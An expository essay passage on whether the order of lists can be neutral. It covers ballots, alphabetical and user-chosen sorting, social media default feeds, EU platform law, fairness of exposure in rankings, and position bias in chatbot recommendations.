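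A plumber who adds four As to his name to top an alphabetical list does nothing for his customers, whereas sorting by price encourages him to cut his price, which saves them money. But sellers may lower only the price that the list displays. McDevitt found that the "A" plumbers were more likely to charge a fixed fee for a visit, so a list sorted by hourly rate could make them look cheaper than they are.

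Putting the most popular options first may save many customers time, but coming first also makes an option more popular. In the earlier cafeteria example, dishes A and B each outsell the other when listed first. If the director always puts the previous day's best-seller first, the dish that is first on the first day will remain first.

Incumbents who are listed first have the same advantage, because the votes they gain help them to be incumbents next time. Santa Monica argued that most voters mainly decide whether to keep the incumbent, so they should be able to find the name quickly. The judges in *Gould v. Grubb* answered that the ballot could simply label the incumbent. MIT Election Lab recounts that Alaska did this in November 2026, when two men called Dan Sullivan ran for the Senate. The state rotated the names and labelled one of them "Incumbent".

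A brief supporting Santa Monica argued that someone has to benefit from being listed first, so the city might as well give that benefit to incumbents. This resembles Sunstein and Thaler's argument about the cafeteria. The Supreme Court of California rejected the brief's premise because rotating the order can largely remove the advantage. Rotation works for an election with thousands of ballots, but not for a single sign with room for only one order. The court's more fundamental objection, that a government may not deliberately favour incumbents at all, applies in both cases.

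### Rules chosen before anyone knows whom they favour

A defender of fixed rules might reply that a rule is fair if people adopt it before they know whom it will help. This resembles John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Someone who didn't know her own surname would have no self-interested reason to prefer alphabetical order.

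A fixed rule can order a list neutrally only if the people who adopt it can't predict whom it will favour. Alphabetical order usually fails this test because everyone already has a name. Five camera makers could agree on alphabetical order before naming their cameras, but they would then compete to find the earliest name. So the feature that the rule sorts by must also be hard to change once the rule is known. A randomly drawn alphabet meets both conditions if officials draw it after candidates have registered. If they kept the same alphabet for the next election, everyone would know whom it favoured.

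Even when nobody knows whom a fixed order will favor, it equalizes only the chances, not the results. If the five makers draw one order for all hundred lists, each still averages 20 first places, but the standard deviation is 40, compared with 4 if they draw a new order for each list. A large company might not mind the gamble, but a small one that would go bankrupt after a hundred lists without a first place has good reason to insist on separate draws.

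People can also learn of a rule's effects after adopting it. Whoever first made surname order the default in Canvas may have had no idea that it would affect grades, but anyone who keeps it after reading Pei and colleagues knows which students it puts at a disadvantage. That person is in the position of James, the manager who inherited a cafeteria layout and could see its effects. Economists who stay with alphabetical credit are in a similar position, and they have alternatives. Weber (2018), in *Alphabetical name ordering is discriminatory and harmful to collaborations*, suggests that equal contributors draw lots and say so in a footnote, or take turns if they often write together.

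People can usually still use alphabetical order for looking things up. A university could shuffle the essays each time a grader opens them and still list the marks alphabetically, because graders read every essay but look up only one student's mark at a time.

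## Orders that users choose for themselves

Alphabetical order suits a reader who already knows which name she wants. A shopper looking for a cheap washing machine would rather sort by price, and one who hates replacing things would rather sort by how long the machines last. A printed list can have only one order, but a website can let each shopper choose her own.

Letting users choose the order looks like a good way for a planner to be neutral towards them. If the shopper asks to see the cheapest machines first and the shop obliges, it carries out her judgment, not its own. Likewise, a secretary who sorts letters by date because his boss asked him to takes no view on which letters matter. The order is neutral in justification on the shop's side, because the shop's reason for using it is that she asked, not that cheap machines are better. It also meets Hausman and Welch's objection, since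 only the shopper's will determines the order. A cafeteria director who wanted to give customers what they would choose on their own had to guess what that was, but a shop can use a sort button to ask them.

An order that users choose still favours some products. Sorting by price, for example, benefits the makers of cheap machines. Position effects remain too, but they may do less harm. A shopper who takes the first acceptable machine on a list sorted by lowest price first gets the cheapest acceptable one. If she cares only about price once a machine is good enough, she would have picked the same one after reading the whole list.

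### Nudging oneself

In *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, Reijula and Hertwig (2020) want governments to teach people how nudges work so that people can use them on themselves, a practice they call *self-nudging*. Someone who eats too many cookies can treat her kitchen as a "personal cafeteria", with fruit at eye level and the cookies at the back of the cupboard. Someone who checks social media too often can make a good news site her browser's home page.

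She relies on the same weakness in herself that Carolyn relied on in her customers. But Reijula and Hertwig argue that, unlike Carolyn's customers, she has no outside party bypassing her deliberation by changing her surroundings. She knows how the arrangement works and decides how hard it will be to undo. They offer most of their examples as illustrations, not as tested policies, and they accept that people with little motivation are unlikely to start. But once someone has moved the cookies, the arrangement may keep working on days when their motivation is low.

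They also discuss interviews with customers of a scheme that delivers organic food boxes. Many were unhappy about impulse buying in supermarkets, and most believed that ordering in advance helped them shop as they intended. The scheme still arranges and limits what they can buy, so these customers have partly exchanged one planner for another whose aims they prefer.

Reijula and Hertwig concede that no self-nudge can be "perfectly neutral" between a person's conflicting desires. Suppose someone sets a takeaway app on Monday to list salads first, but on Friday night would rather see burgers first. The app can't list both first. Reijula and Hertwig lean towards the Monday preference because they think failures of self-control cause more suffering than too much discipline, though they mention misers as people with too much. The easier the app's designer makes it to change the setting, the more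 the design favours the Friday preference over the Monday one.

### How the same criteria can give opposite orders

A shop can easily sort machines by price, but a shopper who asks for "quality" leaves the shop to decide whether that means review scores, return rates, the length of the guarantee or laboratory tests. Each measure may put a different machine first, and the shop may have its own reasons to prefer one. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) compare platforms' recommendations with those of an independent adviser and distinguish fifteen other objectives that might lead a platform to recommend something else.

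Even when everyone agrees on the measurements, someone has to combine them. Suppose a shopper says she cares equally about price and durability, so the shop scores each machine on both and averages the two scores. For durability, a machine gets one point for every year it should last. For price, the shop considers two scales. The wide scale runs from 10 points for a free machine to 0 for one that costs £1,000, the most expensive in the shop. The narrow scale runs from 10 points for the cheapest machine on the list to 0 for the most expensive on the list.

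| Machine | Price | Expected life | Average score, wide scale | Average score, narrow scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £200 | 4 years | (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 | (10 + 4) / 2 = 7 |
| B | £300 | 6 years | (7 + 6) / 2 = 6.5 | (5 + 6) / 2 = 5.5 |
| C | £400 | 9 years | (6 + 9) / 2 = 7.5 | (0 + 9) / 2 = 4.5 |

The wide scale puts C first and A last, and the narrow scale does the opposite, although the machines, the shopper's criteria and their equal weights are the same in both columns. The rankings differ because a point for price is worth £100 on the wide scale and only £20 on the narrow one. Rating the criteria "equally important" doesn't specify how much she would pay for an extra year, so the shop in effect decides that when it chooses the scale.

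Changing the weights can also reverse the order. If the shop keeps the wide scale but weights price at 80% and durability at 20%, A scores 7.2, B 6.8 and C 6.6, and an extra year is worth £25.

B never comes first under these rules. Moving from A to B costs £50 for each extra year, while moving from B to C costs only about £33, so anyone who finds the first step worthwhile should take the second too. But the shop might think the shopper wants a machine with no serious fault, and rank each machine by the worse of its two scores. On the narrow scale, B would come first with 5, ahead of A with 4 and C with 0. So any of the three can come first in a list that the shop describes as sorted by price and durability.

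The narrow scale also depends on what else is on the list. Suppose the shop adds its £1,000 machine, which lasts only four years. Nobody should want it, since A lasts as long for a fifth of the price. But it stretches the price scale, so C now scores 8.25, B about 7.4 and A 7. C's maker could therefore move it from last place to first by adding an overpriced machine to the list.

The shop can avoid these choices by asking the shopper what an extra year is worth to her. If she says more than £50, the order is C, B, A. If she says less than £33, it is A, B, C. Between those figures B is last, with A first below £40 and C first above it. But she may not have an answer ready. As with the question about safer roads, her answer may also depend on the first figure she sees, so a slider that starts at £20 might produce a different list from one that starts at £100.

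When a shopper sorts machines by rating, the shop still has to decide how to order those that tie. If 100 machines have ratings of 3, 3½, 4, 4½ or 5 stars, at least 20 must share a rating. The shop can put its most profitable machine first among the five-star ones and still follow the shopper's instructions exactly. It could instead ask her for a second criterion or order the tied machines at random.

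### A menu of criteria also has an order

A sceptic can object that the sort menu is itself a list. Somebody has to put "price" above or below "durability", and people who are influenced by the order of products may also be influenced by the order of criteria. The shop could let shoppers rearrange the menu, but they would need another menu to do that. On this view, letting users choose the order only moves the planner's influence to the menus they use to choose it.

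The influence of order may shrink with each added level of choice. Suppose that the menu has two entries, that 25% of shoppers pick whichever entry comes first, and that 25% buy whichever machine comes first. The order of the menu changes what a shopper buys only if she does both. If the two habits are unrelated, about 6% of shoppers do both, and with a third level, less than 2% would take the first option every time. But a shopper in a hurry is likely to take the first thing she sees at every level. If exactly the same people have both habits, the order of the menu affects 25% of purchases, as many as the order of the machines would have affected without a menu. A shop could find out how much the habits overlap by randomising both orders for the same shoppers.

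The order of the menu of criteria seems likely to matter less than the order of the machines, because people already know what a price is but may never have heard of most of the machines. A menu of four criteria is also short enough to take in at a glance. If a shopper has a criterion in mind, the shop can avoid ordering a menu at all by asking what matters to her and sorting by her answer. But asking favours criteria that come readily to mind, and a shopper may not think of noise until she has lived with the machine.

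So the sceptic is right that the influence needn't reach zero, but wrong that it must stay the same. A bigger limitation is that a shopper can't sort by a criterion the shop has left off the menu, however settled her preferences are. If she wants a machine that is cheap to repair and the menu has no entry for repair costs, the order of the entries makes no difference to her.

### People who keep the default

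Shoppers who never open the menu see the *default sort*, the order a list has before the user changes it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how many people can stay with a default. In 2023 the social network X offered two feeds. An algorithm chose and ordered the posts in the default feed, while the other showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. Among active American users in the study, 76% said they used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

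On TikTok, the share who leave the default seems far smaller. Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), citing Politico, reports an EU official's figure that only 0.2% of users choose the feed without personalisation. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one comes from a survey of active users and the other from an official's remark, and the alternative feeds differ.

Neither number measures how many people prefer the default, since some may not know they can change it and others may have no preference about the order of posts. To apply Goldin's method, a platform would have to make the chronological feed the default for a random group of users and count how many switched back.

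If a user has no criteria, the planner has no judgment of hers to carry out. A shop could show nothing until she picks a criterion, but if she doesn't care, she may just pick the first one listed. It could show the machines in random order, which would be tiresome with 100 of them. Or it could choose a default order, which it would have to justify without appealing to her wishes.

### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds

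In an early experiment, published in *Science* in 2023, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, those users saw a substantially different mix of political posts and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

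That experiment only switched the algorithm off, while Gauthier and colleagues also switched it on for some users. They randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Those who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no significant change in their political attitudes, much as on Facebook and Instagram. But those who moved the other way became more conservative on several questions, though their party loyalties didn't change. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely than people who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

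Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain much of this difference. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. At the end, 11.7% of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Users who later turn the algorithm off still follow those accounts and see their posts. In a small sample of recorded feeds, people whom the experiment had moved to the algorithmic feed would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts on their *chronological* feeds than people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout.

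This is a problem for the idea that a planner merely carries out the user's judgment. The platform has influenced even an order like "newest first, from the accounts I follow", because it helped to choose the accounts. Similarly, a shopper who asks to see her favourite brands first may have come to like them because the shop used to put them at the top.

The X experiment doesn't isolate the effect of position, because the algorithm adds posts from other accounts as well as reordering the ones a user would have seen. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older, and more of them had been to college. Adjusting for such characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control. They also describe a more direct test of order, in which other researchers used a browser extension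 to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and hostility towards the other party up or down within people's feeds on X. This affected how users felt about their political opponents.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users some control over these orders. Article 27 requires online platforms to state in plain language the main criteria their recommender systems use, why some count more than others, and how users can change them. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the part of the screen where the list appears. Article 38 adds that platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling, which means predicting what people want from data about them. That option doesn't have to be chronological or the default.

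Knowing the criteria may not be enough for users to work out the order. If a marketplace announced that it weighed price and durability equally because its customers cared about both, users would still need to know the scales used for each to tell whether machine A or machine C came first.

The first court ruling on users' right to choose came from the Netherlands, where the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over Facebook and Instagram. According to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, Meta had hidden the alternative feed behind a logo, and the apps returned to the profiled feed each time a user opened them. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta. Fabbri (2026) reports in *Ineffective by design* that the judges thought having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy. Self-nudging would be impossible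 under these conditions, because its advantage is that a person has to make the effort only once.

The court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choices until they changed them and to make the alternative easy to find. Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, though about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old limit after 50 days. In that appeal, Meta no longer disputed that it had broken the law, but said it would dispute this in separate proceedings. By May it had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

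Part of the appeal was about the regress. Bits of Freedom argued that a small downward arrow beside the words "For You" didn't make it clear enough that Instagram had another feed. The judges disagreed, because the arrow is a common symbol for a menu. Bits of Freedom also complained that users who choose the other feed lose some functions, but the judges didn't consider this because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to it. EDRi says that before the ruling these users lost direct access to their messages. Few people may choose the order they prefer if the platform takes away useful functions when they do.

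Fabbri notes that the European Commission, the main enforcer against the largest platforms, has not issued an official interpretation of how they should let users switch. But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises platforms in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) to present the options equally and not to nudge users towards profiling. Equal places in the menu would still do little to make the options equal if the profiled feed were on by default.

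The Commission has also challenged TikTok's default feed under a different part of the Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. On 6 November 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that the feed can lead people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, including ones about sadness or body image. TikTok calls the findings inaccurate. The Los Angeles Times' *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos* (2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences and stop relying on how long they watch. The dispute is about how to measure a vague criterion, "videos this user wants". A user may watch a video about extreme dieting to the end because it upsets her, and a feed that relies on viewing time will then show her more like it.

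## Ranking by merit and sharing attention

Someone who types "hurricane" into a search engine usually can't name the page she wants, so an alphabetical list wouldn't help her. A random order would be worse, since most web pages have nothing to do with hurricanes. She wants to see the most relevant pages first, just as a traveller may want to see the best hotels first when booking in a city she has never visited. A planner who refused to judge the options couldn't give either of them that ranking.

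That judgment can also ruin a business. Phillips-Brown (2023) recounts in *Algorithmic neutrality* how the British comparison-shopping site Foundem fell from Google's top three results to the 70s when Google changed its algorithm in June 2006. Yahoo and Microsoft still ranked it near the top. Foundem's founders, Adam and Shivaun Raff, later started a campaign for *search neutrality*, the principle that search engines should rank pages by relevance alone.

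### Whether a search engine can be neutral

Lucas Introna and Nissenbaum had argued more broadly in *Shaping the Web* (2000) that search engines systematically give some kinds of site prominence at the expense of others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. Phillips-Brown describes one of the accidents. Early search engines treated a link from another page as a sign of relevance, but people link more often to dominant voices than to minority ones, so the engines tended to overrate dominant voices and underrate the others. Introna and Nissenbaum doubted that the market would correct such biases. One reason for doubt is that users can't know they have missed a page they never see.

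The law professor James Grimmelmann, in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, replies that nobody has said what a neutral search engine would do. He finds eight meanings of the phrase and rejects them all. In a summary on his blog, Laboratorium (2011), he calls the idea that search engines shouldn't differentiate between websites incoherent, because people use search engines to make useful distinctions between them. He argues that a rule to maximise relevance would be too vague for a regulator to enforce, since search engines have to guess what each user wants. A rule to return only "good" results would let the regulator decide what users may see. He also expects low-quality sites to complain about neutrality whenever better sites outrank them.

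Grimmelmann's argument is strong against a legal duty to be neutral, but it doesn't rebut Introna and Nissenbaum's criticism. A search engine that underrates minority voices is doing its own job badly, and its critics can say so without describing a perfectly neutral ranking. Grimmelmann's later article *Speech Engines* compares search engines to advisers who help users reach their own goals. A good adviser isn't neutral between the options, but clients can still object if she is careless or takes bribes.

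A ranking by merit can't be neutral in justification, because it depends on judging some options better than others. Phillips-Brown's definition, which measures neutrality against an aim, suits advisers better. If a search engine aims at relevance, it is neutral only if no other value affects the ranking. A teacher who ranks students by their participation can still be neutral, but not if she also favours those whose parents donate to the university.

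He then argues that search engines can't be neutral even in this sense, because relevance has several dimensions. Suppose one page explains in detail how hurricanes form and describes an obscure hurricane, while another explains the subject briefly and describes Hurricane Katrina. The first is more informative, but the second covers a more popular topic. Aiming for relevance doesn't determine how much each dimension should count, so some other value has to determine it. Knowing the user's purpose may settle the question, but a curious child exploring the subject has no purpose precise enough to settle it.

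Choosing at random doesn't solve this problem either, according to Phillips-Brown. As with the camera maker who entered three models, somebody has to decide what counts as one option. A newspaper choosing one candidate to interview from two Democrats and four Republicans can give equal chances to the candidates or to the parties, but not to both.

The argument shows only that some rankings can't be neutral. A page about mushrooms is less relevant to hurricanes on every dimension, so a search engine can put it below both hurricane pages without relying on any value besides relevance. There is also still plenty of bias to criticize, since Phillips-Brown distinguishes two kinds. Outside values *complement* relevance when they decide the order of pages that relevance doesn't settle, which is unavoidable. They *override* relevance when they put a less relevant page above a more relevant one, which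 a search engine can avoid.

### What users lose without a ranking

Expedia, a travel site, showed some of its users hotels in random order. Like California's ballot lottery, this separates the effect of an option's position from the effect of its quality. Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, found that a hotel's position in the list affected whether people looked at it in detail, but not whether they booked it once they had looked. So travellers don't seem to treat a high position as a recommendation, because a recommendation should still have influenced them when they compared the hotels they had opened.

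Ursu estimates that each place further down the list costs the person searching $1.92 on average. Suppose a traveller sees a list of 30 hotels, three of which would suit her. In a random order, the first of those three is on average in about eighth place (31/4 = 7.75). A perfect ranking would put one of them first. If every place costs her $1.92, the random order costs her about $13 more on average.

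That cost is noticeable for one booking and much larger across all of a site's customers. It would grow with the length of the list, so a random order of the whole web would be useless. But *Do we really buy ‘Top-Rated’ deals when we shop online* (2018), a summary of the study by its publisher, INFORMS, notes that a ranking can save people money even if the hotel they choose isn't near the top. A ranking can therefore be useful without being exactly right, which leaves some room to adjust it for the hotels' sake.

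### No favours for the ranker's own products

European law requires a narrower kind of neutrality, which concerns who owns the options. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google about €2.4 billion for favouring its own comparison-shopping service over rivals such as Foundem. The Court of Justice upheld the fine on 10 September 2024. Mondaq's *The CJEU confirms Google Shopping* explains that the judges found Google's conduct discriminatory and outside fair competition, but didn't hold that favouring one's own products is unlawful as "a general rule".

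The Digital Markets Act turned this into a standing ban for the largest platforms. Under Article 6(5), they must not rank their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies, and must apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google another €460 million for breaking this rule. According to its *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google gave its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results higher places and better visuals than those of rivals. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* reports that the nine services included a browser version of solitaire.

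The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply. Google said in July that it was considering an appeal (Kirkwood, *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*, 2026). The appeals described in Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), from November, concern separate orders about Android and sharing search data.

This rule avoids most of Grimmelmann's difficulties, and he treats antitrust as a legitimate concern. A regulator can ask whether Google's hotel site would keep its place if another company owned it and nothing else changed, without knowing the correct ranking of every hotel site. The rule requires neutrality in procedure for one feature, ownership, and leaves the search engine free to use all the others.

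A ranker can still exploit that freedom. Suppose Google's flight search were faster than its rivals but covered fewer airlines. Google could put its own service first by giving speed a high weight, without including ownership in the formula. The service would keep its place if Google sold it, so the ranking would pass the test. But if Google chose the weight for that reason, the ranking wouldn't be neutral in intention. In Phillips-Brown's terms, Google's interests would complement relevance without overriding it. A regulator would need evidence of why Google chose the weight, such as internal emails.

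Neutrality between Google and its rivals also affects businesses that are neither. Engadget's *Google will 'degrade' Search in Europe to avoid EU fines* describes the layout Google has planned. One specialised search engine, such as Expedia, will appear at the top with full details, followed by two others with fewer details. Individual hotels, airlines and restaurants will come below them, without real-time prices. Google says that its earlier changes cut free direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30%, and that the new ones will make search worse. It has an interest in saying so, and it designed the layout itself. But if comparison sites move up the page, other results have to move down. Article 6(5) doesn't specify whether an independent hotel should come above or below Expedia.

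### Attention in proportion to merit

Even a ranker with no products of its own may treat options unfairly if a tiny difference in merit produces a large difference in attention. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives the example of six applicants for a software job, each scored for relevance, meaning the share of employers who would find that applicant suitable. The three men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, so sorting by relevance puts all the men above all the women.

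To measure the result, Singh and Joachims use *exposure*, the attention an option can expect from its place. A common assumption is that the option in place j gets attention of

v(j) = 1/log₂(1 + j).

First place then gets 1, second 0.63, third 0.50, and so on down to 0.36 for sixth. The women's average relevance is only 0.03 lower than the men's, but by this formula they get about 45% less exposure. (Singh and Joachims put the gap at 30%, which doesn't match their formula.)

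They propose a weighted lottery over orders, in which better options come first more often but not always. It resembles Broome's suggestion that people with unequal claims should get unequal chances. Suppose two options have merits of 0.51 and 0.49. If the better one always comes first, it gets 1/1.63 of the attention, or about 61%, and the other gets 39%. To share attention in proportion to merit, let p be the probability that the better option comes first. It gets attention of 1 when it is first and 0.63 when it is second, so

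p + 0.63(1 − p) = 0.51 × 1.63,

which gives p ≈ 0.54. The better option comes first 54% of the time and gets 51% of the attention.

Sharing attention in proportion to merit is different from sharing clicks that way. If people click on an option when they notice it and find it relevant, its clicks depend on attention multiplied by merit. Merit then counts twice, because attention is already proportional to it.

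| Rule | Better option first | Shares of attention | Shares of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | 100% | 61% and 39% | 62% and 38% |
| Attention in proportion to merit | 54% | 51% and 49% | 52% and 48% |
| Clicks in proportion to merit | 50% | 50% and 50% | 51% and 49% |

The last row is a uniform random order. Singh and Joachims note that this holds for any number of options, because options get clicks in proportion to their merit only if they all get the same exposure. Someone who considers clicks in proportion to merit fair for hotels would therefore have to accept a completely random list, even though it is worse for travellers.

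With more than two options, a computer first chooses the probability of each option appearing in each place, so that users get the most relevant results possible while exposure stays fair. It then finds a lottery over complete orders that produces those probabilities. For n options, such a lottery never needs more than (n − 1)² + 1 orders, so 26 of the 720 possible orders are enough for six applicants. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to each user's identity, so that a user who repeats a search sees the same order. Fairness then depends on having many users, since each draw can put only one option first.

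### What the lottery costs users

In the example with two options, the lottery does slightly worse than the fixed ranking. Multiplying each option's attention by its merit and adding the results gives the fixed ranking a score of 0.819 and the lottery 0.816, which is 0.4% lower. A user who reads only the first result finds something relevant 50.1% of the time with the lottery and 51% with the fixed ranking.

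The loss stays small because the lottery matters only when the options are close in merit. If the merits are 0.60 and 0.40, the better option comes first 94% of the time. If they are 0.80 and 0.20, the better option gets only 61% of the attention even when it always comes first. That is less than its 80% share of the merit, so there is no reason to ever put the worse option first. For two options whose merits sum to 1, the loss never exceeds about 1.3%.

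Giving options equal attention regardless of merit can make a ranking much less useful. When six applicants' relevance ranges from 0.82 down to 0.77, equal average exposure for the men and the women lowers Singh and Joachims's score for the ranking's usefulness by 0.4%. But if the women's relevance scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same rule would lower it by about a fifth, because employers would spend half their attention on people they didn't want. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, notes that some measures of fair exposure account for merit and others deliberately leave it out.

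Proportional shares can also serve users badly when there are many bad options. Suppose users read only the first result, and a search finds one good page with a merit of 0.9 and 100 spam pages with a merit of 0.03 each. The spam pages' merits add up to 3, so the good page would come first on only 23% of searches (0.9/3.9). A spammer could reduce this further by making more pages, so Grimmelmann's warning about spammers applies here. The obvious remedy is to exclude pages below some standard before holding the lottery, but the search engine then has to judge merit twice, once to set the standard and once to weight the chances.

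Some rankers have a setting that controls how random the order is. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) tests one, called α, in a lottery for the documents that an AI system retrieves before writing an answer. One way to build such a setting is to raise each option's merit to the power α and use the results as lottery weights. With merits of 0.51 and 0.49, the better option comes first 51% of the time if α is 1, and 98% of the time if α is 100. Raising α helps users but hurts the makers of weaker options, so no value is neutral between them.

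The right balance between merit and shared attention depends on what is in the list. Singh and Joachims think books in a library have little claim to be seen by a reader looking for another book, while job applicants have a much stronger one. A hotel is probably in between, since its owners depend on bookings but the traveller is paying.

Attention can also be a burden, which makes equal attention a questionable goal when one group wants less of it. *Signed Exposure* (Leshchikova and Klimov, 2026) uses a survey of 2,499 people to model software agents that start conversations with people on a dating platform, some of whom would rather be left alone. Giving groups equal exposure reduces successful contacts by only 0.2% to 2.3%, but people in one group then get 1.7 times as much unwanted contact as people in the other.

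### Who measures merit

A lottery weighted by merit is neutral in procedure only in the way that listing the cheapest option first is, because someone still has to choose and measure the feature that sets the weights.

The scale matters too, as it did when a shop combined price and durability. Suppose two hotels have average ratings of 4.5 and 3.5 stars, on a scale from 1 to 5. If merit is measured by these ratings, the better hotel should get 56% of the attention, so it should come first 78% of the time. But one star is the worst possible rating, so the site might count it as zero merit. The hotels' merits are then 3.5 and 2.5, and the better hotel should come first 87% of the time, even though the guests' opinions haven't changed. A fixed ranking doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on which hotel is better, not on how much better it is.

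But a fixed ranking is more sensitive to small mistakes. If the ranker accidentally reverses merits of 0.51 and 0.49, the better option's share of attention falls from 61% to 39%. Under the lottery, it falls from 51% to 49%. Small dishonest adjustments also have less effect under the lottery, so a ranker who wants to help its own product has to distort the scores much more to get the same result. This seems the best reason to call the lottery more neutral than a fixed ranking. The lottery doesn't stop a ranker who is willing to distort the scores that much, however. A ranker that scores the weaker option at 0.60 and the better one at 0.40 can put the weaker option first 94% of the time.

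Mistakes in merit scores can be hard to see from shares of attention alone. Leshchikova and Klimov show that if a platform measures one group's merit less accurately, that group can get more exposure even though the platform chooses the wrong people within it. An auditor who checked only exposure might mistake this for an improvement in fairness.

Merit scores often come from clicks, so an early lead can sustain itself, as it did when a director always put the previous day's best-seller first. Singh and Joachims assume in their calculations that the ranker knows the true merits, but they point to methods that correct for the effect of position on clicks. An experiment like Expedia's can supply the data these methods need, so a site that wants to rank hotels by merit may first have to show some travellers a list in random order.

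Attention is hard to measure as well. The formula assumes it depends only on place, but a hotel with a striking photograph in third place may draw attention away from the first two. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (Heuss and Sarvi, 2022) proposes a lottery that avoids orders where such effects make exposure impossible to estimate reliably. In tests, the lottery greatly reduced the number of such orders without making the results less useful or less fair.

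Sellers may not care about attention for its own sake. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) points out that the income a seller gets from the same exposure can vary with the context, and proposes sharing income fairly instead. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) argues that on platforms that match people with each other, fair exposure is at best a rough guide to whether users will stay. Coming first in a search for Saturday night might greatly help a hotel with 40 empty rooms but does nothing for one that is already full. To share bookings fairly, the site would have to know how many rooms each hotel had left and whether they were empty because of bad luck or bad service.

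## How listing order affects chatbot recommendations

A traveller on a hotel site can scroll through all 30 hotels it lists. If she asks a chatbot instead, it may name three, or only one. Chatbots often choose from a longer list they have received as text, such as search results or a shop's catalogue. The order of that list can affect which options the chatbot recommends, and the order in which it names them can affect which one the user picks.

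When a chatbot gives a short answer, the order also determines which options it names. Under Singh and Joachims's attention formula, the fourth option in a list gets 86% as much attention as the third. If the chatbot names only the top three, the fourth gets none, however narrowly it missed third place.

The order in which a chatbot reads the options matters more when it recommends only one. Suppose two cameras, Aster and Zephyr, are about equally good, and the input order determines which one the chatbot ranks first in 20% of conversations. If the chatbot names both, and a quarter of users buy whichever is named first, the input order determines 5% of sales (0.20 × 0.25). If it names only its top choice and everyone buys that camera, the input order determines 20% of sales.

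### How a set becomes a sequence

A set of cameras has no order, but the large language models behind chatbots work on text, which does. Let f be the model, and let φ be the step that writes the user's question q and the cameras into a single text. A model without *position bias* would give the same answer for both orders:

f(φ(q, Aster, Zephyr)) = f(φ(q, Zephyr, Aster)).

The design of an ordinary language model doesn't guarantee that it will recommend the same option when the list is reordered. The model has to use the position of words, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things, and it may also use position when the order carries no meaning. In most chatbots, the model processes each word using only the words before it, so an earlier option's description can affect how the model processes a later one, but not the reverse. Training may add to the effect, since people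 often put the best item at the top of a list.

Preferring options listed early is sometimes sensible. If a good search engine ranked the cameras, first place is evidence of quality, but not if the list is in random order.

Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, distinguish position bias from *token bias*, a preference for particular labels such as "A". In most multiple-choice tests the first option always has the label "A", so the two biases look the same. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, separated them by numbering the options backwards, with the highest number first. The models still favoured early options, which points to position as the main cause and suggests that changing the labels alone would not fix the problem.

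### Films, books and long lists

Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, told the model Llama 3.3 70B which films a person had liked and asked it to rank 10, 20 or 30 others for that person. They then gave it the same films in reverse order. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of film pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in different orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated ones average 0.

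With 10 films, tau was 0.67, so reversing the input changed the order of about one pair in six. With 30 films, tau was 0.47, and more than a quarter of the pairs changed order. For books, tau fell from 0.55 with 10 titles to 0.47 with 30.

Some of this is chance, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. In one test with 10 films, about 5% of pairs changed between runs with the same input order, compared with 18.5% when the order was reversed.

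Bito, Ren and He (2026) later removed this random variation in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* by reading the rankings directly from the probabilities the model calculates. They gave three small models each list in 20 different orders. With 25 films or books, two input orders led to different answers for 15% to 21% of pairs, depending on the model and the data. One model, Llama 3.2 3B, favoured films near the end of the input.

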